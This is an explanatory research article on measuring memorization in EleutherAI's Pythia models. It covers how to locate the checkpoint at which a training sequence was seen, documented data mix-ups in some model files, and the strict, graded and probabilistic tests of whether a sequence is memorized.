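# Studying memorization in language models with Pythia's known training sequences

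## Memorization in language models and why Pythia suits its study

A language model has memorized a piece of text when training has stored it, in some form, well enough for the model to reproduce it. Memorization is hard to study in most models because their developers keep the training data secret. Pythia, however, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, comes with the training text, the exact order in which the models received it, and copies of each model saved throughout training.

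### What a language model computes

A language model predicts text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, called the prompt, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model again.

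These probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that start out random. In each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and looks up the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is about 0.1 for a token with a probability of 90%, and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the average loss over the batch, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. Training does not distinguish between learning a rule of grammar and storing somebody's telephone number, since both lower the loss.

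Adding up the logarithms over a whole passage y₁ … yₙ gives its log-likelihood:

log P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A language model ordinarily gives a long passage a very low probability, because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, give the example of a 50-token passage in which each correct token has a probability of 90%. The chance of producing the whole passage is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That is still very high for a passage of this length, and a model that reaches it has usually memorized the text.

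Many tests of memorization use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The same prompt then always yields the same continuation, so the model either reproduces the passage or does not. The decoding method affects what counts as memorized. If every correct token has a probability of 60%, greedy decoding reproduces a 50-token passage every time, while random sampling would reproduce it about once in 120 billion attempts.

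### Inside the transformer

The Pythia models are transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the smallest Pythia model and 5,120 in the largest. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward part, and both add their results to each vector.

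Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes how relevant each earlier token is and brings in information from those tokens in proportion. No other part of the network moves information between positions, so the opening words of a passage can influence a later prediction only through attention.

The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function that suppresses most negative values, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. In Pythia, the MLP and the attention heads process the same input in parallel, whereas in many transformers the MLP runs after the attention heads and uses their output.

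After the last layer, one more table converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. This table and the embedding table take up nearly three quarters of the smallest model's 70 million weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who introduced the models in *Pythia*, therefore recommend counting only the remaining weights when comparing sizes.

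### Why memorization matters

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini notes that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, can output text from its training data word for word without any meaningful prompt. This is far too unlikely to happen by chance, so the text must come from the weights. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which concerns its outputs, so a model can have memorized text that no known prompt extracts.

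Some of that text may be private. The Pile, the public English collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia, includes emails from the energy company Enron, according to *Pythia-70M*, EleutherAI's documentation page for the smallest model. Researchers disagree about how large the danger is. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that verbatim reproduction of such data is an overrated threat, especially for text that occurs fewer than four times in training, because huge collections and few passes over them dilute the effect of any one document. That argument is much weaker for documents with many copies. It also rests on an empirical claim about how much repetition memorization needs, which researchers can check only if they know what text the model was trained on and how often.

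Copyright has made memorization a pressing issue. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from commercial chatbots despite their safeguards. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits that accuse generative AI of infringing copyright. Courts disagree about whether a model itself contains copies of the works it has memorized. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Munich court again treated memorization inside a model as infringement, though that judgment is not final.

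The European Union's highest court may not settle the point soon. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court to reject two questions about model training in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. One reason was that nothing proved Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Keeping training data secret therefore makes work harder for courts as well as researchers.

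A person or publisher who finds their text in a model may want it removed. In the first Munich case, the court accepted that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a model but still required providers to prevent further infringements, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Output filters can hide memorized text, but removing it from the weights is harder and requires knowing how the model memorized it.

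Some memorization is useful, since a model needs to recall facts and users may want the exact words of a famous speech or a software license. Biderman and colleagues tested Pythia on trivia questions and counted how often the names and things in each question occurred in the text each checkpoint had seen. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, a pattern emerged after about step 65,000, some 45% of the way through training, in which accuracy rose with that count. Smaller models largely lacked this pattern. If repetition helps a model retain facts as well as exact wording, suppressing everything learned through repetition would also suppress useful facts.

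### The design of the Pythia suite

Pythia consists of sixteen models in eight sizes. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the original Pile and one on a deduplicated version.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Vector length | Weights outside the embedding tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 18.9 million |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 85.1 million |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 302 million |
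| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 806 million |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 1.21 billion |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 2.52 billion |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 6.44 billion |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 11.3 billion |

The Pile draws on 22 sources, including academic papers, web pages, books, video subtitles and computer code. EleutherAI deduplicated it by estimating how much documents overlap and removing near-copies above a threshold of 0.87. This cut the collection from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion.

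Every model was trained for 143,000 steps. Each step updated the weights once, using 1,024 training sequences, which are blocks of 2,048 tokens. A full run therefore used about 146 million training sequences, or 300 billion tokens. That is a little less than one pass over the original Pile and about one and a half passes over the deduplicated Pile. The second pass over the deduplicated Pile begins near step 99,000.

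EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each Pythia model. They cover the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step to the end of training. Other model families of the time offered far fewer. Counting the model with the fewest checkpoints in each family, GPT-Neo had 30, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2.

In an earlier release of Pythia, which still circulates, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used about 4 million tokens per step, twice as many as the others. EleutherAI retrained the suite partly to give every model the same number of tokens per step, so the same step number can correspond to different amounts of training in the two releases.

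### What the training record makes possible

When a model with secret training data reproduces a sentence, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model was trained on it. The sentence may be easy to predict, or the prompt may have steered the model towards it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a published test for memorization. The test searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts success as memorization. With Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on a well-known saying of the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended.

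The remedy is to run the same test on text that the model cannot have seen but that otherwise resembles the training text in source, format and length. The difference between the two results is the evidence of memorization. On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen 10-token continuations about a quarter as often as continuations from its training data. Without the comparison, every training continuation it reproduced would have looked like memorization.

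Good comparison text is scarce for a finished model, since articles from after its training differ from older ones in subject and vocabulary. For Pythia's intermediate checkpoints, the rest of the training data can serve as comparison text. At step 80,000, a model has trained on the sequences from the first 80,000 steps but not on the roughly 64.5 million from the remaining 63,000. Because EleutherAI shuffled the documents before training, the two groups are alike on average, apart from whether the model has trained on them. Later sequences can still repeat earlier ones, either because the data contains copies or because of the second pass over the deduplicated Pile, so researchers have to check for earlier appearances.

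The shared data order also allows comparisons across sizes. Researchers can take one sequence, find the step at which every model was trained on it, and see which models reproduce it afterwards. However, the models also differ in ways other than size. The smaller models were trained with higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, and the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model. Comparing the original and deduplicated models gives evidence on the effect of duplicated text, although the deduplicated models are trained on part of their text twice because of the second pass.

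A finding from a single training run may also be a coincidence. EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, one of a set of later reruns with 154 checkpoints each, uses a different random seed and data order from the original run. A finding that holds across such reruns is less likely to depend on one particular data order.

Pythia dates from 2023 and is small by the standards of 2026. EleutherAI built it for research and never trained it to follow instructions as a chatbot does. How much Pythia memorizes is a poor guide to how much larger models memorize. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of a book lies in 50-token passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time when given the preceding 50 tokens. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share was 0.40% with Pythia 12B and 90.89% with Llama 3.1 70B, a model about six times as large. Both had trained on the book.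 For the less famous novel *Sandman Slim*, the shares were almost equal, at 0.34% and 0.38%. Pythia is more useful for studying how memorization comes about, though those results also need checking on larger models before anyone relies on them.

### The questions researchers ask

In *Position: Don't Just “Fix it in Post”*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask why a model developed a behavior during training, as well as why the finished model shows it. For memorization, the first question is which of its many millions of training sequences a model stores. They consider it an open problem to predict this for a large model without fully training it.

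It is also unclear how memorization depends on when a model sees a text during training. Models might memorize later text better because less training follows to overwrite it, or they might memorize best when half-trained. To learn what causes memorization, researchers have to separate the effects of timing from those of repetition, model size and the predictability of the text.

Researchers also try to find where a model stores a memorized passage, which could be in a few neurons or attention heads, in certain layers, or across the whole network. The location affects whether developers can remove the passage. They could switch off a handful of neurons that serve only that passage, but if it depends on the same weights as ordinary English, removing it may damage the rest of the model.

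## Finding out which sequences a checkpoint had already seen

All of these questions require knowing which training sequences a checkpoint had already seen. A researcher can look up a sequence's position in EleutherAI's published data and use it to calculate the training step at which the model saw that sequence. The arithmetic is simple, but several details of the files and models can make the answer wrong.

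### Reading out a batch

EleutherAI offers both versions of the Pile as files of tokens, already shuffled and ready to cut into training sequences. Ecosyste.ms' *EleutherAI/pythia*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives the procedure:

1. Download the pre-shuffled files for the original or the deduplicated Pile, whichever the model trained on.
2. Merge the parts with the script `unshard_memmap.py`, and copy the index file into the same folder.
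3. Run `batch_viewer.py` with the first and last step of interest. The script rebuilds the output of the dataloader, the part of the training program that hands out batches, and saves it as a table of token numbers with one training sequence per row.

Pythia's tokenizer turns the token IDs back into text. Downloading the Pile elsewhere and tokenizing it again is not a safe substitute, because the result may not be in the same order. The full data takes up hundreds of gigabytes, but researchers studying the deduplicated models can query it online without downloading it. The Hugging Face user pietrolesci has published that data with each sequence labeled by batch number.

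EleutherAI distributes a second set of files, with "idxmaps" in their names, for people who want to retrain the models. These files contain whole documents, which EleutherAI's training software, GPT-NeoX, shuffles and cuts up as it loads them, so reading the files straight through will not produce the batches that the models received.

### From position to checkpoint

The conversion rule comes from a discussion on EleutherAI's GitHub page. A user, prakharg24 (2023), in *Batch Viewer*, asked how to reconstruct the batches, and the Pythia developer Hailey Schoelkopf explained that item j of batch k is at position 1,024k + j, counting everything from zero. For a sequence at index i, this gives:

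batch k = i ÷ 1,024, rounded down

place in the batch j = i − 1,024k

The sequence at index 50,000,000 is in batch 48,828, at place 128, because 50,000,000 divided by 1,024 is 48,828.125. Batches are numbered from 0, so the model trains on this one in its 48,829th update. A checkpoint at step c holds the weights after c updates, so it has been trained on batches 0 to c − 1. The checkpoint at step 48,000 was therefore saved before the model trained on the sequence, and the one at step 49,000 is the first saved afterward.

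| Index of the sequence | Batch | Place in the batch | First checkpoint to have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4 | 904 | step 8 |
| 600,000 | 585 | 960 | step 1,000 |
| 50,000,000 | 48,828 | 128 | step 49,000 |
| 50,176,000 | 49,000 | 0 | step 50,000 |
| 146,431,999 | 142,999 | 1,023 | step 143,000 |

Index 50,176,000 is easy to get wrong because it falls in batch 49,000, but the checkpoint at step 49,000 was trained only on batches up to 48,999. The last row is the end of the run, since 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences make 146,432,000 in total.

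After the first thousand steps, the checkpoints are too far apart to show the immediate effect of one batch. In the example, 171 more updates follow before EleutherAI saves the weights, and the gap can be as large as 999 updates, or about a million other sequences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats all sequences from the same 1,000 steps as if the model had seen them at once. A researcher who needs finer timing has to use the closely spaced early checkpoints or resume training from a saved checkpoint.

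The rule needs adjusting for some models. The earlier release of the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used double-sized batches, so its checkpoint labelled step 1,000 comes from update 500. EleutherAI chose the labels so that the same label means the same number of tokens. From step 1,000 onwards, the table still gives the right checkpoint but not the right number of updates. The earlier release has no closely spaced early checkpoints such as step 8. For the later reruns with other random seeds, EleutherAI's *Pythia-31M-seed7 GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* links to separate index files. Looking up a sequence from a rerun in the main files would return unrelated text.

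### What a training sequence contains

Each stored sequence has 2,049 tokens, one more than the models read at a time, because a model has to predict the token after each one it reads. The first 2,048 tokens are the input, and the last 2,048 are the correct answers. The model never has to predict the first token of a sequence, since nothing comes before it.

A researcher who writes their own code to read the pre-shuffled data has to split one long stream of tokens into sequences of 2,049 tokens. Splitting it every 2,048 tokens shifts each sequence by one more token than the last, so by index 50,000,000 the error is 50 million tokens, or about 24 batches. One participant in the GitHub discussion reported a length of 2,050, so it is worth comparing a few rows with the output of EleutherAI's own script.

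A training sequence can contain text from several documents. EleutherAI joined the shuffled documents end to end and cut the result into fixed lengths, so one sequence can hold the end of a news article, a short email and the start of a computer program. The model can use the email as context when it predicts the text of the program. Schoelkopf said that a special end-of-document token separates the documents, as does the project's documentation. But several users could not find this token in the files, and Lesci later wrote in the discussion that the Pythia runs had not used it. Inserting the missing tokens would shift all the text that follows.

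Without markers between documents, a passage chosen for a memorization test may span two unrelated documents. The files also do not record which of the Pile's sources a document came from, so a researcher who wants to study only emails or only academic papers has to identify them from the text.

### Text seen earlier, twice or never

The index of a sequence shows when the model trained on that copy of the text, but the model may have trained on another copy much earlier. Suppose the passage at index 50,000,000 also occurs at index 3,000,000, in batch 2,929. The checkpoint at step 48,000 precedes the later copy, but it isn't a valid "before" measurement, because every regular checkpoint from step 3,000 onwards was saved after the model trained on the earlier copy. The deduplicated models have this problem too. EleutherAI removed duplicates by comparing whole documents, so a software license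 or a famous quotation can still appear in many different documents.

The remedy is to search the training data for the passage and use its earliest occurrence. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, built an index of the first 100,000 batches that shows which ones contain a given run of eight tokens. The index took up 1.4 terabytes. An exact search still misses copies with small changes, such as a different date or spelling.

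The standard Pythia models trained on only 300 billion of the original Pile's 334 billion tokens, so about a tenth of it was left out. Finding a document in the Pile therefore doesn't prove that these models trained on it. For this reason, Biderman and colleagues advise researchers to count from the supplied dataloader.

The deduplicated Pile has the reverse problem, because its 207 billion tokens ran out before training ended. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 × 2,048), so the first pass, or epoch, should end near step 98,700. Lesci and colleagues instead end the first epoch at step 95,000 and count steps 96,000 to 143,000 as the second. They give no reason in their main text. Rounding in the token count cannot explain the difference, since 95,000 steps cover only 199 billion tokens. The figure may come from the common description of the run as about 1.5 epochs, because 143,000 divided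 by 1.5 is about 95,300, although the token counts give 1.45 epochs.

The cautious choice is to treat checkpoints up to step 95,000 as first-epoch models and leave out those between 95,000 and 99,000 until someone locates the first repeated documents. This requires a text search because, according to Kuditipudi and colleagues, EleutherAI reshuffled the data for the second epoch, so a document's second position cannot be calculated from its first. The document may also have different neighbors the second time, so searching for a short passage is safer than searching for a whole training sequence.

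Deduplicated models run out of unseen training text for comparison when their second epoch begins. At step 80,000, a deduplicated model has about 19 million new sequences left, less than a third as many as a model trained on the original Pile. For checkpoints in the second epoch, comparison text has to come from outside the training data, such as the Pile's validation set. By the end of the run, a deduplicated model has seen about 45% of its text twice and the rest once, so two sequences can differ in exposure even if neither has a duplicate in the Pile.

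### The doubtful case of pythia-2.8b-deduped

All of this assumes that a model was trained on the data named in its documentation, which is probably false for EleutherAI's widely used *pythia-2.8b-deduped* (2023). Its documentation lists the deduplicated Pile, but Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that it was trained on the original Pile. They tested whether the probabilities the model gives to sequences correlate with the order of those sequences in training. The p-value was 10⁻⁶⁰, which is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the model were independent of that data order.

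The blog post *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* used a different check. It trained the model's published starting weights on the original and deduplicated versions of the Pile, then measured the distance between the results and EleutherAI's published checkpoints. The original Pile came closer in every set-up where both were tried. In the most accurate set-up, the distances were 2.36 for the original and 2.63 for the deduplicated version. For pythia-70m-deduped, whose documentation nobody had questioned, the deduplicated Pile came closer, with a distance of 113 after 1,000 steps compared with 122 for the original.

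These gaps are small, and shuffling also affects the distances. A 70M model that the author retrained on deduplicated data, shuffled by another method, was about as far from the published checkpoint at step 128 as one retrained on the original Pile (5.14 against 5.06). The author calls the evidence for the 2.8B model "convincing but not conclusive". The statistical test is much stronger evidence. Since the two methods work differently and agree, researchers should not rely on the documentation here.

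If this mistake occurred, looking up the model's batches in the deduplicated files would return the wrong sequences at every step. The model would also have had no second epoch, and comparing it with the standard 2.8B model would not show the effects of deduplication.

EleutherAI does not appear to have issued a formal correction. Its staff helped the blog post's author, and Stella Biderman confirmed which software versions the original training had used. The author also found corrupted files for the standard model, pythia-2.8b, and EleutherAI was repairing them when the post appeared. In some file formats, every checkpoint held the same weights, which were almost identical to those of the finished deduplicated model. In another format, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model's checkpoint at the same step.

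A user of either 2.8B model should therefore first load two distant checkpoints and confirm that they differ from each other and from the other model's checkpoints. The user should then check the data order. A model usually predicts sequences from the last few batches before a checkpoint slightly better than sequences from the batches just after it. If this difference appears with the original Pile's order but not with the deduplicated Pile's, the model trained on the original. Studies that can use the 1.4B and 6.9B models instead avoid the problem.

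A similar mix-up affected the smallest models. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see* (2026), an independent review of the released files, found that until late February 2026, the repositories for the 14M and 31M models, which EleutherAI added after the original suite, held models trained on the deduplicated Pile. Models trained on the original Pile have since replaced them under the same names. Two studies that name the same model may therefore have used different ones, so researchers should record the exact version of the files as well as the name.

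### Optimizer states and resuming training

Some experiments continue training from a checkpoint, for instance to insert a new sequence and see whether the model memorizes it. These experiments need the optimizer state as well as the weights. Pythia's training program used Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients (how the loss changes as the weight changes) and one of their squares. These averages are the main part of the optimizer state, and Adam uses them to set the size of each update. If a researcher restarts from the weights without them, the first updates will differ from those of the original run even on identical data.

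Optimizer states can now be downloaded for many Pythia checkpoints, although EleutherAI's older documentation offered them only for the final step and asked researchers to email for the rest. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* lists them for all 154 checkpoints of the 1B model, as does the page for the 31M rerun with seed 7. The independent review found many more, but with inconsistent names and gaps in coverage, so it is best to check that the files exist for the chosen model and step before designing an experiment that needs them. For the current 2.8B models, the blog post's author found only one sound repository in GPT-NeoX format, `neox-ckpt-pythia-2.8b-deduped-v1`. An older repository for the deduplicated model and both repositories for the standard model held corrupted files.

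Even a complete set of files may not reproduce the original run exactly. The review found that the saved states it sampled also contained the position in the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random number generator, but it describes exact continuation as unproven until someone replays a step and gets the same loss and weights. The blog post's author used the original software versions but could not match the run exactly from step 0. The original run split each batch across 64 processors. With 8 or 16, the author had to process each batch in several rounds, and more rounds led to larger deviations. The likely cause is rounding, since adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums.

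A resumed run with an inserted sequence will differ from EleutherAI's next checkpoint for reasons unrelated to the insertion. To isolate the insertion's effect, a researcher can resume training twice from the same checkpoint on the same hardware, once with the sequence and once with the original data, and compare the results.

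## Deciding whether a sequence is memorized, and in what sense

A checkpoint may not have memorized a sequence it was trained on, so memorization must be tested separately. Tests differ in how much text the model has to reproduce, how exactly, and in how many attempts. Most Pythia studies rely on one strict test, partly because there is a public list of every training sequence that passes it.

### Exact reproduction and the memorization score

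Under the strict test, a piece of training text is k-extractable if the model generates it word for word when given the k tokens before it. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to Pythia with greedy decoding, a 32-token prompt and a 32-token continuation, so "32-extractable" in Pythia studies describes 64 tokens of training text in all.

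They also defined a memorization score for partial matches. For a training sequence S, a model's output G, a prompt of M tokens and a continuation of N tokens:

score(M, N) = (1/N) × Σᵢ₌₁ᴺ 1(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i})

The term 1(…) equals 1 if the two tokens at that position match and 0 if they differ. A sequence is extractable if its score is exactly 1. One of their illustrations has ten tokens after the prompt "The patient name is":

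| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Jane | Doe | and | she | lives | in | the | United | States | . |
| Model's output | John | Doe | and | he | lives | in | the | United | Kingdom | . |
| Match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7, even though the model got the patient's first name, sex and country wrong. A high score does not mean the model has revealed the sensitive part of a text.

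The score is also sensitive to small shifts in position. In another illustration, the training text continues "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model writes "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". The phrase "on trial for tax" appears one position late, so only the first three tokens match and the score is 0.3.

Biderman and colleagues expected the scores to follow a roughly exponential distribution. If a model had a fixed chance of getting each new token right, longer matches would become steadily rarer. Instead, the 12B model's scores had a large spike at exactly 1. They concluded that a typical memorized sequence continues well past the 32 tokens tested, and their main results barely changed when they required 64 matching tokens. The standard 12B model scored 1 on 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million. Some of these are texts, such as numbered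 lists, that a model can complete without having stored them.

### Testing only the first 64 tokens

These figures cover only the start of each training sequence. A forward pass, which runs a model on a text without updating its weights, takes about a third as much compute as a full training step. Biderman and colleagues tested seven checkpoints, and running all the training data through them would have taken more than twice as much compute as training the model. They therefore tested only the first 64 of each sequence's 2,048 tokens, which reduced the compute to roughly 7% of training.

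The test does not cover the remaining 97% of each sequence. If a model has memorized an email address at token 900, the sequence still counts as unmemorized unless the model also reproduces the opening. The openings are a fair sample of the Pile's subject matter because EleutherAI cut the sequences at arbitrary points in the documents. However, they all fall at the start of the model's context window (the text a model can process at once).

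The start of a training sequence may be unusually favorable to memorization. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with book passages, some of which they repeated up to 128 times. The models reproduced the most text when the prompt came from the start of a training sequence. Recall fell sharply when the prompt started even 50 or 100 tokens later, and longer prompts only partly made up for the drop.

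If Pythia behaves the same way, a larger share of the text is memorized in the openings than in the rest. But the effect could be weaker in Pythia, because Xu and colleagues repeated each passage at the same position every time, whereas the copies of a software license in the Pile fall at many different positions. Testing a random sample of later passages would show whether the shares differ, and would take modest effort.

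### Graded measures

The strict test doesn't distinguish a model that gets 31 of 32 tokens right from one that gets none right. Token accuracy does, because it measures the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. At each position, a researcher gives the model the true preceding text and checks whether its most probable next token is correct, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. If all 32 tokens are correct, greedy decoding would also have reproduced the passage, so a single forward pass gives both the token accuracy and the strict result.

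Some measures ignore position. *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures the share of the true continuation's n-grams (runs of n tokens) that occur anywhere in the model's output, and classes a sequence as memorized if that share is above 0.5. With single tokens, 19% to 22% of the sample counted as memorized for models of every size. With runs of five tokens, the figure was about 3% for the 6.9B model and below 1% for the 160M model.

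Much of the single-token figures probably comes from commas, articles and other tokens that appear in almost any continuation. Zhang and colleagues treat this measure as equivalent to the original memorization score, but the original counts a token only if it is in the right position. Two studies that both report a "memorization score" may therefore measure different things.

Log-likelihood is more sensitive than any count of matching tokens because it registers changes in probability that are too small to change which token the model ranks first. But ordinary, predictable prose also scores well, even when it hasn't been memorized. Measuring how much training on a sequence improved the model's prediction of it requires an estimate of how well the model would have predicted it without that training. Counterfactual memorization is based on this comparison.

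The same probabilities show how easily a user could extract a passage by asking repeatedly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts have at least a probability p of producing it once or more. If q is the probability of success in one attempt, the condition is:

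1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

One run of the model on the prompt and the true continuation is enough to compute q, which is the product of each correct token's probability under the chosen sampling method. Hayes and colleagues checked this by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the formula. Cooper and colleagues used the same method in their study of books.

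In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B ranked the correct token first at every position of a 50-token continuation except the 37th, where it ranked second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and produced different text from then on, so the strict test counts the passage as not extractable. When they sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each position, the probability of getting the whole passage was 16.2%. At that probability, a user who makes 14 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once.

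They applied the method to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, using 50 tokens of each as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The rates can't go higher because the method samples only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can't produce a passage that needs a less likely one.

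For a user who makes only a few attempts, though, greedy rates can overstate the risk. With Pythia 2.8B, the share of emails with at least an even chance of extraction matched the greedy rate only after more than 17 attempts per email. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, an older EleutherAI model trained on the Pile, but a lower rate under repeated sampling.

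With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To estimate how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues ran the test on 10,000 spam emails that Pythia had not trained on. Given 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of these emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. The gap is large, but spam differs from office correspondence in ways that could affect the result. For an intermediate checkpoint, a closer comparison would be emails from the part of Pythia's training data that the checkpoint had not yet reached.

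### Published labels that do not reproduce

Biderman and colleagues published a list of the 32-extractable sequences for each Pythia model, and many later studies take their examples from it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) retested sequences from the list and found that, across model sizes, around 10% to 20% were not 32-extractable.

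Only a small fraction of tokens were wrong, so Eichin and colleagues attribute the mismatch to small numerical differences in hardware and software. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a small rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that greedy decoding gave different outputs when the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size were varied. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 nearly removed the variation.

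A strict test over 32 tokens magnifies such errors, because a sequence fails if even one token changes. If errors at different positions are independent, an error rate of about one token in 300 would make 10% of the sequences fail, and one in 140 would make 20% fail. The numerical explanation is therefore plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by recreating the original set-up. The estimate is also rough, since Eichin and colleagues used only 64 memorized sequences per model.

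They did not measure the opposite error, in which a sequence missing from the list turns out to be extractable. Even a low rate of this error could matter, because far more sequences are unlisted than listed. The list for the deduplicated 12B model has about 1.9 million entries out of 146 million training sequences. If just 0.1% of the rest were extractable on another machine, the list would be missing about 145,000 sequences.

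Yes-or-no labels are least reliable for sequences near the boundary. When a sequence is extractable at one checkpoint but not at the next, the model may have forgotten it, or two nearly tied tokens may have switched rank. Label errors also limit how accurate any method of predicting the labels can appear.

Using 32-bit arithmetic does not correct labels that someone else computed under different conditions. Eichin and colleagues used it for every model except the 6.9B and still found mismatches. It is safer to rerun the test on one's own machines, record the hardware, precision and batch size, and set aside sequences in which the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. Reporting token accuracy as well shows how many tokens the model got wrong in a failed sequence.

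### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even with reliable labels, extractable sequences are a mixed group that includes Bible verses, software licenses and lists of consecutive numbers. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the published list for the deduplicated models into three classes:

- Recitation covers sequences whose 32-token continuation occurs more than five times in the training data.
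- Reconstruction covers sequences that repeat a short pattern or count upward, such as "181 182 183".
- Recollection covers everything else.

To count duplicates of a continuation, they computed a numerical fingerprint for every run of 32 tokens in the data, found the runs whose fingerprints matched the continuation's, and confirmed that the tokens were identical. A copy that differs by one token is therefore not counted. Only the continuation has to match, so a common license that follows an unusual prompt is still classed as recitation.

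The test for templates splits the text into pieces and tries different intervals between them. The text is a template if the pieces at each interval are either all the same or numbers that rise by a constant amount. A highly duplicated template apparently counts as recitation, since none of the published examples of reconstruction occurs more than four times.

Prashanth and colleagues based the cutoff of five on perplexity, which is calculated from a model's average loss on a text and measures how poorly the model predicts it. In Pythia 12B, the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized sequences differed most for text with six copies and were nearly the same for highly duplicated text. Cutoffs of 1 and 10 did not generally work better. The cutoff is a reasonable convention, but there is little reason to think that memorization works differently on either side of it.

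Recitation is by far the largest class at every size:

| Deduplicated model | Memorized sequences | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 411,000 | 88.1% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| 410M | 811,000 | 85.2% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| 1B | 1,033,000 | 85.0% | 4.8% | 10.2% |
| 6.9B | 1,680,000 | 84.3% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,871,000 | 83.7% | 2.9% | 13.3% |

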